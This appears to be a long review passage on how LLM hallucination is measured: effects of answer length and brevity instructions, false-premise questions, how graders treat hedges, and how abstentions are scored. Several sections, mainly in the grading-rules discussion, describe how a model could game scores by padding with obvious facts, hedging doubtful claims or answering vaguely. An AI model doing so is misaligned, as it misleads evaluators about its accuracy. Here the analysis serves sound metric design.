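In an experiment reported in *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), models edited physicians' replies to patients to make them more empathetic. When the original reply was under 200 characters, the edited version contained 1.45 to 1.90 times as many facts, depending on the model. When the original was over 600 characters, the number of facts hardly changed. Most models were less accurate on the short replies, where they added the most. Mistral's precision, for example, was 65% on short replies and 88% on long ones. Gemini 2.5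 Flash also added facts to short replies, but its precision stayed between 90% and 95% at every length. Adding material therefore doesn't have to lower precision if the model can support what it adds.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had already found errors of this kind in summaries, though their results on length were mixed. In *FaithBench*, they expected longer source passages to cause more hallucinations, but some of their ten models hallucinated more often on shorter passages. In a random sample of these cases, the models had often added information that was not in the source. The pattern may not hold for ordinary summaries, because they deliberately chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, and few of their passages were longer than 400 words.

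In RAGTruth, the average number of marked passages per news summary was 0.29 for the shortest group of source articles and 0.44 for the longest. Source length made almost no difference in question answering or in descriptions of businesses. Niu and colleagues suggest that the sources for those two tasks were more structured, so extra length did not make them much harder to understand.

Neither dataset establishes how response length affects the error rate. Bao and colleagues plotted hallucination rates against summary length but drew no conclusion, noting that different models write summaries of different lengths, so comparing long and short summaries partly means comparing models. Niu and colleagues found that errors were more common near the end of answers and news summaries, as one would expect if models become less reliable as they go on. In descriptions of businesses, however, relatively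 more errors appeared in the first half, often in statements about a business's attributes, so the location of errors depends partly on where the difficult material comes.

### Longer answers that scored better

One recent result seems to contradict this. While building a hallucination detector, Fujikawa and Sato (*Max-pooling Network Revisited*, 2026) had three models answer LongFact prompts. Adding an instruction to write about 180 words covering three numbered aspects, each explained in four to five sentences, reduced the share of responses labeled as hallucinated from 83.6% to 12.3% for Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 72.8% to 14.8% for Llama-3.3-70B. The share barely changed for Llama-3.1-8B, a base model not trained to follow instructions, falling from 92.9% to 90.4%.

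Asking for even more text lowered the hallucination rate further. When instructed to write about 750 words on ten aspects, the two instruction-tuned models gave answers about four times as long, but the hallucination rates in the same training data fell to 7.0% for Mistral-Nemo and 3.6% for Llama-3.3-70B. If each claim had been as reliable as before, the share of responses with at least one error would have risen to roughly 41% and 48%, respectively.

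The explanation is probably that GPT-5 mini graded each response as a whole, giving it a single label based on its own knowledge, without reference answers or a web search. If a 750-word answer makes 60 claims, a 3.6% chance of containing any error would mean that only about one claim in 1,600 was false. In Zhao and colleagues' study, GPT-4o got about one claim in 32 wrong in its 500-word answers to LongFact prompts. Llama-3.3-70B is unlikely to have been fifty times as reliable, so the grader almost certainly missed some false claims.

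GPT-5 mini may also have marked short answers down for being incomplete. Fujikawa and Sato compared its labels with human ones on a different test, TruthfulQA, and found 95.3% agreement. But the model rejected 8.5% of the answers that people had labeled correct, typically because they were hedged or incompletely phrased. Prompting for several fully explained aspects would make such rejections less likely, even if the individual claims were no more accurate.

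Some of the improvement could still be real. Fujikawa and Sato write that asking for length changes the factual content of the answers, and a model told to cover ten aspects of a subject may write a little about each instead of giving obscure details about a few. That would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o was more accurate when it divided the same number of words between two topics. Grading the original and longer answers claim by claim would show how much of the drop came from better claims and how much from judging the whole answer more leniently.

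## Why brief answers can also be less accurate

GPT-4o's biographies were more precise when they were short, but models told to be brief can be more likely to repeat false information. In *Phare*, a benchmark by the French company Giskard, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on questions based on misinformation, and 11 of the models did significantly worse when told to answer concisely.

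### What Phare measured

Phare has four types of hallucination question, in English, French and Spanish. Factuality questions ask about facts from news articles and Wikipedia. Misinformation questions come from satirical websites such as The Onion and from ironic forum posts. Debunking questions present conspiracy theories, pseudoscience and urban legends. Tool questions test whether a model passes the right inputs to an external program.

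The conciseness result comes from 876 misinformation questions. One asked which country planned to deploy elite units to secure French institutions if the Rassemblement National won the elections. The plan came from a satirical story, but one answer described a confidential agreement under which Italy would send Carabinieri.

Each model answered 430 of these questions with a neutral instruction, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user", or with no instruction. It answered the other 446 with an instruction to be concise, be brief or use "a few words". GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then voted on whether each answer passed. If the question assumed an invented event, the model could pass by saying that the event never happened or that it didn't know of the event. If the question was reasonable and only the original answer was a joke, the model passed unless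 it presented the joke as fact, so a different wrong answer would still pass. The score therefore measures resistance to misinformation rather than general accuracy.

Le Jeune and colleagues put the largest drop at 20% but show individual models' scores only in a chart. Press accounts say that Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 84% to 64% and GPT-4o from 74% to 63%. If these figures are right, the 20% is in percentage points, and Gemini's failure rate more than doubled, from 16% to 36%. The paper's significance tests are roughly consistent with the press figures. Gemini's p-value is below 0.0001, as a 20-point drop would produce. GPT-4o's is 0.0079, which for groups of this size implies a drop of eight or nine points rather than 11. The press figures may include questions that Giskard keeps private, whereas the paper used the public set.

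Other press coverage is less reliable. The Decoder listed GPT-4o mini and Deepseek V3 among the models with significant drops and described Gemini 1.5 Pro and two Claude models as largely stable. In the paper, the drops were highly statistically significant for Gemini and both Claude models, but not significant for GPT-4o mini or the original Deepseek V3. Those last two models may still have been affected, because a drop of less than about six points would usually be too small to detect with this many questions.

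The graders' verdicts matched human judgment on 94 of 99 misinformation answers. Le Jeune and colleagues balanced that sample by language and verdict but not by length, so the comparison can't rule out that the graders were harsher on short answers. Giskard sells AI testing, and its announcement of the results ends with an invitation to book a demo, so it has a commercial interest in finding problems. However, it has published its code and part of its dataset for others to check.

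None of the 17 models in the study was a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it replies, and newer models have since replaced them all. Berenstein (2025), in *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, describes a later round that included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Reasoning models were better at rejecting explicit false claims, but had no statistical advantage on leading questions and subtle false premises. Berenstein doesn't report results for models that had to be concise, so it is unclear whether the original effect persists.

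### Correcting a false premise

In Giskard's announcement, *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Dora (2025) suggests that brevity can reduce accuracy because effective rebuttals usually need longer explanations. A model asked to be concise must either give a short, fabricated answer or reject the question and risk seeming unhelpful.

ITdaily's *Short answers increase risk of AI hallucinations* illustrates this with the prompt "Briefly explain why Japan won World War II". The answer "Because of its superior navy" fits the request but relies on a false premise. A helpful correction would say that Japan lost and surrendered in 1945, and perhaps suggest which battle or campaign the user might have had in mind. This takes more words because it must address the mistake in the question as well as the question itself.

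However, "Japan lost the war" is no longer than the answer about the navy, and Phare's graders would also have accepted a bare denial or a statement that the model knew of no such event, so a shortage of words can't fully explain the result. The instruction may instead make the model treat the question as a blank to fill in, and asking for "a few words" probably encourages this more than asking for a concise answer. Le Jeune and colleagues pooled the wordings to remove the effects of phrasing, so their result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

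Models can also accept false premises that contradict facts they state correctly when asked directly. *Whispers that Shake Foundations* (2024) reports that Llama-2-13b, an open model from 2023, answered all of 4,004 direct questions correctly but only 24.3% of the matching questions with false premises. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) reports that several models could reject a false premise if the prompt explicitly told them to check for one. On Phare's debunking questions, accuracy fell by up to 15% when the user sounded confident about a false claim. Neither the instruction to check nor the user's confident tone limited the length of the answer.

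The length a correction needs also depends on how the question is phrased. *KG-FPQ* (2024) asks both "Did John Lennon die in Liverpool?" and "Where in Liverpool did John Lennon die?", which test the same false premise. A model can fully correct the first with "No". To correct the second, it has to reject the assumption that he died in Liverpool, and a useful answer would add that he died in New York. If lack of space causes the errors in brief answers, an instruction to be brief should lower accuracy much more on the second question than on the first.

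### Lost qualifications and lost reasoning

Brevity can also make a true statement false by removing a qualification. "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" is true, but "Water boils at 100°C" is wrong in La Paz, about 3,600 meters up, where water boils at around 88°C. Omitting a date can have the same effect. One answer in Vu and colleagues' dataset is that Tesla offers five vehicle models, which was correct when they wrote it in 2023. Without the year, the statement becomes false as soon as Tesla changes the number of models it offers.

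Unlike hedges, these qualifications specify when a claim is true, so removing one can raise the per-claim error rate without changing the number of claims. Such removals are unlikely to explain much of Phare's result, because the typical failure there was treating a joke as real, which a date or condition would not have fixed.

Brevity can also remove reasoning that would have changed the answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. The model can therefore use the intermediate results of a calculation in its final answer, but only if it writes them out first. A limit on the visible reply does not necessarily have this effect on a reasoning model, as long as the model can still work through the problem before replying.

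In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) found that shorter working can sometimes help. Out of 1,485 benchmark problems, Hakim selected 115 on which small models had beaten large ones, then tested seven models on these with different length limits. When math answers had to stay under 50 words and reading-comprehension answers under 10, the large models' accuracy rose by 26 points, from about 40% to 66%, while the small models' accuracy fell by 3 points. But when Hakim asked for only the final answer, accuracy fell in both groups, which Hakim takes as a sign that some reasoning is useful.

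The 26-point gain probably overstates the benefit. Hakim chose problems on which large models had done badly with the original prompt, so almost any change of prompt would probably fix some of their mistakes. Hakim didn't test the brief prompts on the other 1,370 problems, where they might have lowered accuracy. Even among the selected problems, brevity didn't narrow the gap between large and small models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Hakim suggests that the models needed the extra text to connect information from different sentences.

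Some evidence also comes from 2026 models, though it concerns coding. In April 2026, Anthropic instructed Claude Code, its programming assistant, to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days. This is a developer's account of its own product, and it doesn't establish whether lost reasoning caused the drop.

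### How both findings can be true

The length study by Zhao and colleagues and the Phare benchmark gave models different tasks. A biography of a real person has no false premise to correct, and a model with little space can include only the facts it is most confident about. But a question about why Japan won the war has a false premise, so no accurate fact can answer it as asked. The studies probably also covered different lengths, because Zhao and colleagues' shortest biographies were about 100 words and many of Phare's concise answers would have been much shorter. Accuracy could improve as an answer grows from five words to fifty and then decline as it grows from one hundred to five hundred.

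The scoring also differed, since Phare gives one verdict on a whole answer and Zhao and colleagues measured factual precision. The table below applies both methods to four invented answers to the question about Japan and shows whether each contains a false claim.

| Answer | Handles the premise correctly? | Any false claim? | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, accepts the premise: one false claim | No | Yes | 0% |
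| Brief, corrects the premise: two true claims | Yes | No | 100% |
| Long, corrects the premise: ten claims, one wrong date | Yes | Yes | 90% |
| Long, accepts the premise: ten claims, eight true | No | Yes | 80% |

If room for a longer answer leads a model to give the third answer instead of the first, its Phare score improves. If the model would have corrected the premise anyway, the extra length leads it to give the third answer instead of the second, and its precision falls. Both changes can happen in the same model on different questions. Precision is also a poor measure of how well a model handles false premises. The last answer scores 80% because it surrounds a basic mistake with true details about the war.

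Vu and colleagues' results show that which prompt scores better can depend on how answers are graded. They graded each answer once on whether the main answer was correct, and again on whether every claim in it was correct and up to date. On questions about events before 2022, they compared two ways of prompting PaLM 540B, a large Google model, one using worked examples with the reasoning written out and the other using examples of questions and answers without the reasoning. Compared with a prompt with no examples, the examples with reasoning raised the share of correct main answers by 29.7 points, and the plain examples raised it by 21.9. When every claim had to be right, the plain examples gained more, at 36.1 points compared with 26.9 for the examples with reasoning. Writing out the reasoning helped the model reach the right answer, but it also gave the model more opportunities to say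 something false.

GPT-4 showed a similar gap on questions with false premises. It handled 66.9% of them correctly when only the main answer counted. When every claim counted, no model scored above 42.7%, so GPT-4 must have lost at least 24 points. Many of its answers apparently dealt with the premise but added something false or outdated. In a separate experiment that gave models search results, Vu and colleagues found that asking for concise, direct answers produced fewer hallucinations than encouraging longer ones.

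### A test of both effects

An experiment could measure both effects by asking the same model matched questions with true and false premises, such as "Why did Japan lose World War II?" and "Why did Japan win World War II?" It would ask each question under several length limits, from a few words to several hundred. Phare compared concise and neutral answers as separate groups, but comparing answers to the same question would remove differences in question difficulty. If the developer offers a verbosity setting, the experiment could use it alongside written instructions.

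The model should also answer a direct question about each premise, such as "Who won World War II?" *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate: Testing Reasoning Against Priors* (2026) uses this approach to distinguish missing knowledge from a failure to apply it. Many of the errors it reports in frontier models occurred even though the model had answered both supporting questions correctly. The main analysis in the proposed experiment would include only false premises for which the model answered the direct question correctly.

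Graders would mark each answer twice, once for whether it handled the question correctly and once for whether each claim was accurate. They would also need to mark a statement wrong if it was true only with a condition or date that the answer left out. The results should include answer length and the number of claims. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), for example, reported both when it tested a method for reducing unsupported claims. Response length stayed within 0.5% of the comparison condition, and the number of claims changed by between −9.7% and +4.2%, so the improvement is unlikely to have come from shorter or emptier answers.

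Two further conditions would help explain any harm from brevity. In one, the model could reason at length before giving a brief reply, which would show how much of the harm came from lost reasoning. In the other, it would be told to check the premise but would have to answer within the same word limit and without extra reasoning. If it then corrected false premises as often as in long answers, lack of room in the reply could not be the main cause.

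## How hedged statements are graded

A hedge affects how readers take a claim, but grading methods differ in how they score it. Some ignore hedges, some leave hedged claims out of the count, and some mark hedged answers down even when they are right. A model's hallucination score can therefore change with how it expresses uncertainty.

### Four ways to hedge

Suppose a user asks a model when a novelist was born. The correct answer is 1963, but the model's best guess is 1962. The model could hedge that one claim ("She was probably born in 1962"), offer alternatives ("She was born in 1962 or 1963"), or make a vaguer claim ("She was born in the early 1960s"). It could also state 1962 without hedging and add a blanket disclaimer, such as "Some of these details may be wrong."

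A hedge on one claim shows the reader which fact to check. A blanket disclaimer covers a doubtful date and a well-known profession equally, so it doesn't help the reader tell which is uncertain, and a model can attach one to everything it writes. Alternatives narrow the answer to a short list. The vaguer claim is true in this case and contains no uncertain wording, so a grader that looks for words like "probably" will not recognize it as a hedge.

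### One wrong year under four rules

The table scores the wrong year in bare, hedged and vague form under four possible rules.

| Answer | Ignore the hedge | Drop hedged claims | Brier score (lower is better) | Credit specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Born in 1962" | Wrong | Wrong | 1.00 | −1 |
| "Probably born in 1962" | Wrong | Not counted | 0.49 | −1 |
| "Born in the early 1960s" | Right | Right | 0.00 | +0.6 |

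The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome:

Brier score = (*c* − *o*)²

Here *c* is the confidence, and *o* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The table treats a flat statement as 100% confident and "probably" as 70%. The values in the last column come from *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). A true claim scores 1 at full precision and 0.6 in a coarser version, an omitted claim scores 0, and a false claim scores −1.

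The vague answer scores best under all four rules, and each rule can be exploited. If the grader ignores hedges, a model can avoid errors by being vague. "Born in the twentieth century" is less likely to be wrong than "born in the early 1960s", yet it counts as just as correct. This rule also doesn't reward honest hedging, since a guess gets the same mark with or without a hedge.

A grading rule that drops hedged claims is even easier to exploit, because the model only has to put "I think" in front of any doubtful claim. In the earlier example of a model that is reliable on ten facts and less reliable on ten others, hedging the ten weaker ones would raise its precision from 77.5% to 95%, even though the reader would still receive every false claim.

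The Brier score does reward honest confidence. If a claim has probability *q* of being true, the expected score for stating confidence *c* is

(*c* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term is zero only when *c* equals *q*, so a model can't gain by exaggerating or understating its confidence in a given claim. But it can improve its average score by padding an answer with obvious facts, because the second term is close to zero for an obvious claim and 0.25 for one that is as likely to be false as true.

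The grader also has to convert hedges into probabilities. If "probably" means 60%, the hedged answer scores 0.36, and if it means 80%, the same answer scores 0.64. Asking the model for a percentage avoids this problem. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) did this with several OpenAI models in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* and found that the models consistently overstated their confidence.

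Crediting specificity gives a model a reason to be precise when it can. Suppose it is certain that "the early 1960s" is correct, which scores 0.6, and has probability *p* of being right about the year. Stating the year scores 2*p* − 1 on average, so the model should do so only if it is more than 80% sure. The weakness is in how full precision is defined. Huang and colleagues compare each claim with the model's own first draft, so a draft that already said "the early 1960s" would get the full point. That works for comparing edits of the same draft, but comparing different models would require a fixed standard, such as the precision the question asked for.

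### Hedges in claim extraction

The labels in FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore don't record confidence, so how a hedge affects the score depends largely on how the extractor rewrites the sentence. If the extractor turns "She was probably born in 1962" into "She was born in 1962", the method ignores the hedge. If it skips the sentence as too uncertain to check, the score's denominator excludes the claim. If it keeps the word "probably", the judge has to decide whether evidence for 1963 refutes the claim that 1962 was probable. Running matched hedged and unhedged texts through an extractor would show which of these it does.

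An extractor can also record the hedge separately. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) give the example of a response that calls Barack Obama an American politician and adds, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." Their method treats this as two claims and scores how decisive each one sounds. An evaluator who has both the claim and its decisiveness score can apply any of the first three rules in the table and report how much the choice of rule affects the results.

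### SimpleQA's rules

SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues built at OpenAI, has a detailed policy on hedging. (This is not the Wei who introduced SAFE.) A language model compares each answer with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

Under the grading prompt, a hedge usually doesn't change the grade. In an example about the names of Obama's children, an answer that gives Malia and Sasha but expresses uncertainty is graded correct, while one that says a child may be named James is graded incorrect, even though it recommends checking for newer information.

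Some hedges do change the grade, however. The bare answer "Malia" is incorrect because it is incomplete, but an answer that names Malia and admits not knowing the other name counts as not attempted. If the reference answer is 120k, "100k" is incorrect, but "around 100k" is not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. A model can therefore avoid an incorrect grade by calling a number approximate, but presumably not by expressing doubt about it, as in "I think it's 100k."

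The original prompt marks a list of alternatives as incorrect, even if one of them is right. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up version of the test, changed this rule. An answer can now mention several candidates as long as it settles on one, which the grader then marks. If it doesn't settle on one, it counts as not attempted. Applied to the novelist, the two sets of rules give these grades:

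| Answer (1963 is correct) | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| "1962" | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| "I think 1962, but I'm not sure" | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| "I think 1963, but I'm not sure" | Correct | Correct |
| "The early 1960s" | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| "Either 1962 or 1963" | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| "1962 or 1963, but more likely 1963" | Probably incorrect | Correct |

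Neither version gives credit for "either 1962 or 1963", although that answer would help a reader more than "I don't know". The revised rule at least no longer counts it as false, and still prevents a model from scoring points by listing guesses.

Graders don't always apply such rules consistently. Haas and colleagues had the original grader mark each response ten times, then reviewed the responses on which its grades varied most. Soft refusals and hedges were among the recurring problems. In one case, the question was how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department. The reference answer was seven, but the model replied that the show didn't give an exact number. That reply could be a false claim about the show or a way of not answering. Haas and colleagues set the grader's randomness high, so the test shows which answers are hard to grade but not how often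 grades would vary in normal use. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with two of the grades, but they selected that sample by grade and did not test hedged answers separately.

Other researchers have reused SimpleQA's prompt with different graders. *SealQA* (2025), a benchmark for models that search the web, grades with GPT-4o mini, and *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) grades with GPT-5-mini. Some have also changed the rules. The shortened prompt in *Cortex* (2026) grades incomplete answers as incorrect and answers "too vague to make a factual claim" as not attempted, so "the early 1960s" could plausibly get either grade. A judge prompt in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) allows only two scores, plus an option to flag unclear cases for review. It considers how precise an answer the question asks for and gives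 zero to both partly correct answers and refusals. If the question asked for a year, "the early 1960s" would probably get a zero, just like "1962".

The word "hedging" can be misleading in published results. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) defines its "hedging rate" as the percentage of questions not attempted, and the "Hedged" column in SimpleQA Verified's results, where Claude Opus 4 has 64.5%, means the same thing. An answer such as "I think it was 1962" doesn't count toward either figure, because the grader marks it as an attempt. The rates mostly reflect abstention, but they also include some vague answers and lists of possible answers with none chosen.

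### Graders that mark down uncertain wording

Hedges may affect a language model's grading even when the grading rules give them no weight. Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, tested this with the EMBER benchmark. They took 2,000 answers to factual questions, half by GPT-4 and half by Microsoft's New Bing, that people had marked as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o then added common expressions of certainty or uncertainty without changing the facts, and people checked the results. Five language models graded each version against a reference answer.

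GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were stated plainly but only 73.7% when they were hedged. It also rejected more of the incorrect answers when they were hedged (88.6%, up from 82.1%), as one would expect if hedging made it stricter about all answers. People had marked 84.4% of GPT-4's answers as correct. The table below combines the results for correct and incorrect answers to show the accuracy each grader would have reported.

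| Grader | Plain answers | Same answers, hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 88.5% | 42.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 85.0% | 81.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 72.0% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 74.3% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 64.0% |

With GPT-4o as the grader, a model that hedged every answer would appear 17 points less accurate even if it made no additional factual errors. GPT-4-turbo was the exception, accepting slightly more answers when they were hedged. The size of the penalty also depended on which system's answers were graded. GPT-4o's acceptance rate for New Bing's correct answers fell by only 6.6 points when they were hedged.

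Human graders showed almost no such bias. Three groups of three people graded the same 100 answers, with each group grading one version. They graded plain answers correctly 87.3% of the time and hedged ones 87.0% of the time. The sample is too small to rule out a bias of a few points, but a shift as large as GPT-4o's would have been obvious.

The wording of the hedges may explain some of the penalty. One hedge was "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a grader could reasonably read as declining to answer. The graders could only choose between correct and incorrect, so they could not record an answer as declined. The effect was smaller for GPT-4o when it had to choose the correct one of two responses to an instruction. It chose correctly 93.3% of the time when neither response was hedged and 88.3% when only the correct one was.

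All five graders are old. Fujikawa and Sato's more recent check of GPT-5 mini suggests the problem persists, but their figure doesn't separate hedged answers from incompletely phrased ones. An evaluator can test a current grader by adding hedges to answers with known grades and counting how many verdicts change.

### Rewarding hedges that match the model's confidence

None of this measures whether a model hedges the right claims. Yona, Aharoni and Geva proposed doing so by comparing how certain a claim sounds with how certain the model is. They estimate the model's confidence by asking the same question 20 more times and counting how many of the new answers do not contradict the original. Another language model estimates the claim's decisiveness, meaning the probability that a reader would give it based on the wording alone. The score is

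faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

where the average is over the claims in the response. If 12 of the 20 new answers are consistent with 1962, the model's confidence is 0.6. The flat answer "1962" has a decisiveness of 1 and a faithfulness of 0.6. If "probably 1962" has a decisiveness of 0.7, its faithfulness is 0.9.

This calculation doesn't use the true year, so a model that wrongly answered "1962" every time would get a perfect score for stating it without hedging. Faithfulness measures whether the wording matches the uncertainty suggested by the model's repeated answers, so it can't replace a measure of accuracy.

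Models differ in how often they are confident, so Yona and colleagues give every confidence level from 0 to 1 equal weight in the score. A model that always sounds certain or hedges at random then scores about 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, GPT and Gemini models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 because they never hedged. Asking the models to express uncertainty raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra, but many scores barely changed. The models often hedged answers they were confident in and stated doubtful ones flatly.

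Asking for less specific answers when the model was unsure did not help either, with scores of 0.51 to 0.54. This is partly because the measure averages equally across confidence levels. A model that answers "the early 1960s" instead of "1962" becomes more confident in its answer, but the averaging removes the benefit. The measure rewards hedging in words but gives almost no credit for giving a vaguer answer when that is appropriate.

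Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, repeated the test with 16 models and ten datasets. When the models were not told to express uncertainty, their average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), which uses the same measure, interprets 0.5 as no relationship between wording and confidence and 0 as a complete reversal, so some of these models scored worse than random hedging would. With the best of several simple prompts for each dataset, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62, though these figures are somewhat inflated because Liu and colleagues chose the best prompt after seeing the results.

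Their own method has a language model write instructions for another model to assess its confidence before answering. They report that it improved faithfulness by up to 61% and that people preferred the resulting answers in 83% of comparisons.

The scores also depend on which judge rates decisiveness. Liu and colleagues compared judges' scores with human ratings of hedging phrases and found a correlation of 0.67 for their own setup, but only 0.21 for the original setup from Yona and colleagues. Even the better setup's scores often differ from people's ratings of how certain a phrase sounds.

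Faithfulness is different from calibration, which is how closely expressed confidence matches the frequency of being right. Liu and colleagues calculated Brier scores from the models' internal confidence and compared them with faithfulness across datasets. The correlation was positive for all 16 models, though weak for several. Since a lower Brier score is better, the models' wording tended to be more faithful on datasets where their confidence was a worse guide to the truth. Improving faithfulness therefore doesn't guarantee better calibration, or the reverse.

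Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, define calibration by the text's effect on the reader. Someone reads a model's text, then assigns a probability to each possible answer to a related question. The model is linguistically calibrated if those probabilities are accurate. For example, about 40% of the answers to which readers give a 40% chance should be right.

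This approach can put every kind of hedge on the same scale. Band and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability the reader gives to the correct answer. Like the Brier score, this measure rewards honest probabilities. The reactions in this table are invented.

| Text about the novelist | Reader's probability for 1963 | Score (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "Born in 1962" | 1% | −4.6 |
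| "Born in the early 1960s" | 25% | −1.4 |
| "60% likely 1962, 30% likely 1963" | 30% | −1.2 |
| "Either 1962 or 1963" | 50% | −0.7 |

Vague answers lose some of their advantage when the score depends on how well a reader can use them to answer questions, because "the twentieth century" is little help to a reader who has to name a year. The alternatives that SimpleQA's original rules mark as incorrect do best. But the score varies with the reader and the questions, and a false claim doesn't lower it if none of the questions concern that claim.

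Band and colleagues applied this idea by first training a model on summaries of its own repeated answers, in which the stated confidence in each claim reflected how often it appeared. They then rewarded the model for text that led to accurate forecasts, many of them made by language models acting as readers. They report that the resulting version of Llama 2 7B was much better calibrated than versions trained for factuality, with similar accuracy, and that these results also held for biographies, which were not part of the training.

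### Choosing how specific to be

A model can remove an uncertain detail instead of adding "probably". If the evidence shows that an agreement was signed in Geneva but not when, the model can keep the city and leave out the year. Huang and colleagues tested this by editing GPT-5.4's answers to all 2,280 LongFact prompts. The answers contained 11,705 claims.

For each claim, their system generates a coarser version and estimates how well the evidence supports both. It keeps the original if its support score is above one threshold, uses the coarser version if that version's score is above another, and otherwise deletes the claim. The calibrated version of the system uses separate data to set the thresholds. Among the pairs of thresholds for which a cautious upper estimate of the unsupported share is at most 10%, it chooses the pair with the best overall score. To compute that score, it applies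 the specificity rule from the 1962 example to every claim in the draft and averages the results.

| Method | Claims kept | Precision | Specificity kept | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 11,705 | 92.3% | 100% | 0.846 |
| Withhold whole answers | 7,365 | 98.3% | 62.9% | 0.607 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 92.5% | 0.902 |
| Coarsen or delete, fixed thresholds | 10,948 | 99.3% | 86.3% | 0.852 |
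| Coarsen or delete, calibrated thresholds | 11,085 | 98.7% | 93.8% | 0.913 |

The calibrated system reduced the number of unsupported claims from about 900 to 150 and kept most of the detail. Most of the improvement came from deleting doubtful claims, which alone raised the overall score from 0.846 to 0.902. The totals imply that the system made only about 260 claims less specific, roughly 2% of the draft. Those changes raised the score further, to 0.913.

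With fixed thresholds, the system made about 2,100 claims coarser. This gave it the highest precision of the five methods, but its overall score was barely higher than the unedited draft's. The size of its disadvantage depends on coarse claims earning 0.6 of a point each. With full credit for them, the same edited answers would score about 0.92 under either set of thresholds.

The paper does not say whether people or a language model decided which claims were supported, so it is hard to judge how reliable these figures are. Huang and colleagues also warn that a weak system could look trustworthy by giving vague answers. They recommend reporting precision together with how much specificity the answers keep and how much of that specificity is supported.

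### How readers respond to hedges and length

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how an answer's wording affects people's judgment of it when they don't have a reference answer. In their experiments, 301 participants saw questions with a language model's answer and explanation, then estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The models were correct on 50% to 63% of the questions used in the experiments.

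Participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations tended to overestimate how accurate the models were. Their judgments also separated correct answers from incorrect ones less well than the models' internal probabilities did. For a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues produced explanations in three lengths, each worded to express low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

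Readers may therefore be more inclined to believe the false claims in a long answer, an effect that a per-claim error rate doesn't capture.

When hedging matched the model's internal confidence, participants made more accurate estimates and were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Most of them were not experts in the subjects, so they had to rely heavily on the explanations. Experts might respond less to the wording. The human graders in EMBER could ignore hedges because they had the correct answer, which people asking an assistant for information usually don't have.

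## How to score "I don't know"

TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) was an early test that needed two scores. Its 817 questions invite answers based on common misconceptions about subjects such as health and superstition. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "I have no comment" to every question would score 100% for truthfulness. The test therefore also scores whether each answer is informative. That model would score zero for informativeness, and zero for the share of its answers that are both truthful and informative.

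Later tests of short factual questions, such as SimpleQA, mostly grade replies as right, wrong or not attempted. Policy refusals usually count as not attempted, along with abstentions. Benchmarks combine the three counts into one score in different ways, and the choice of method can change which of two models ranks higher.

### Two models, seven scores

Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions. Model A gets 57 right and 37 wrong, and abstains on 6. Model B gets 40 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 40. In the formulas below, *c* is the number of right answers, *w* the number of wrong ones and *N* the number of questions.

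| Score | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *c* ÷ *N* | 57% | 40% |
| Error rate over all questions | *w* ÷ *N* | 37% | 20% |
| Accuracy among attempts | *c* ÷ (*c* + *w*) | 60.6% | 66.7% |
| SimpleQA's F-score | 2*c* ÷ (*N* + *c* + *w*) | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| Net score | 100 × (*c* − *w*) ÷ *N* | 20 | 20 |
| Score if an error costs 3 | 100 × (*c* − 3*w*) ÷ *N* | −54 | −20 |
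| AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate | *w* ÷ (*N* − *c*) | 86.0% | 33.3% |

Model A scores higher on accuracy and on the F-score. Model B makes fewer errors and has more reliable answers and a much lower hallucination rate. They tie on the net score, which gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention.

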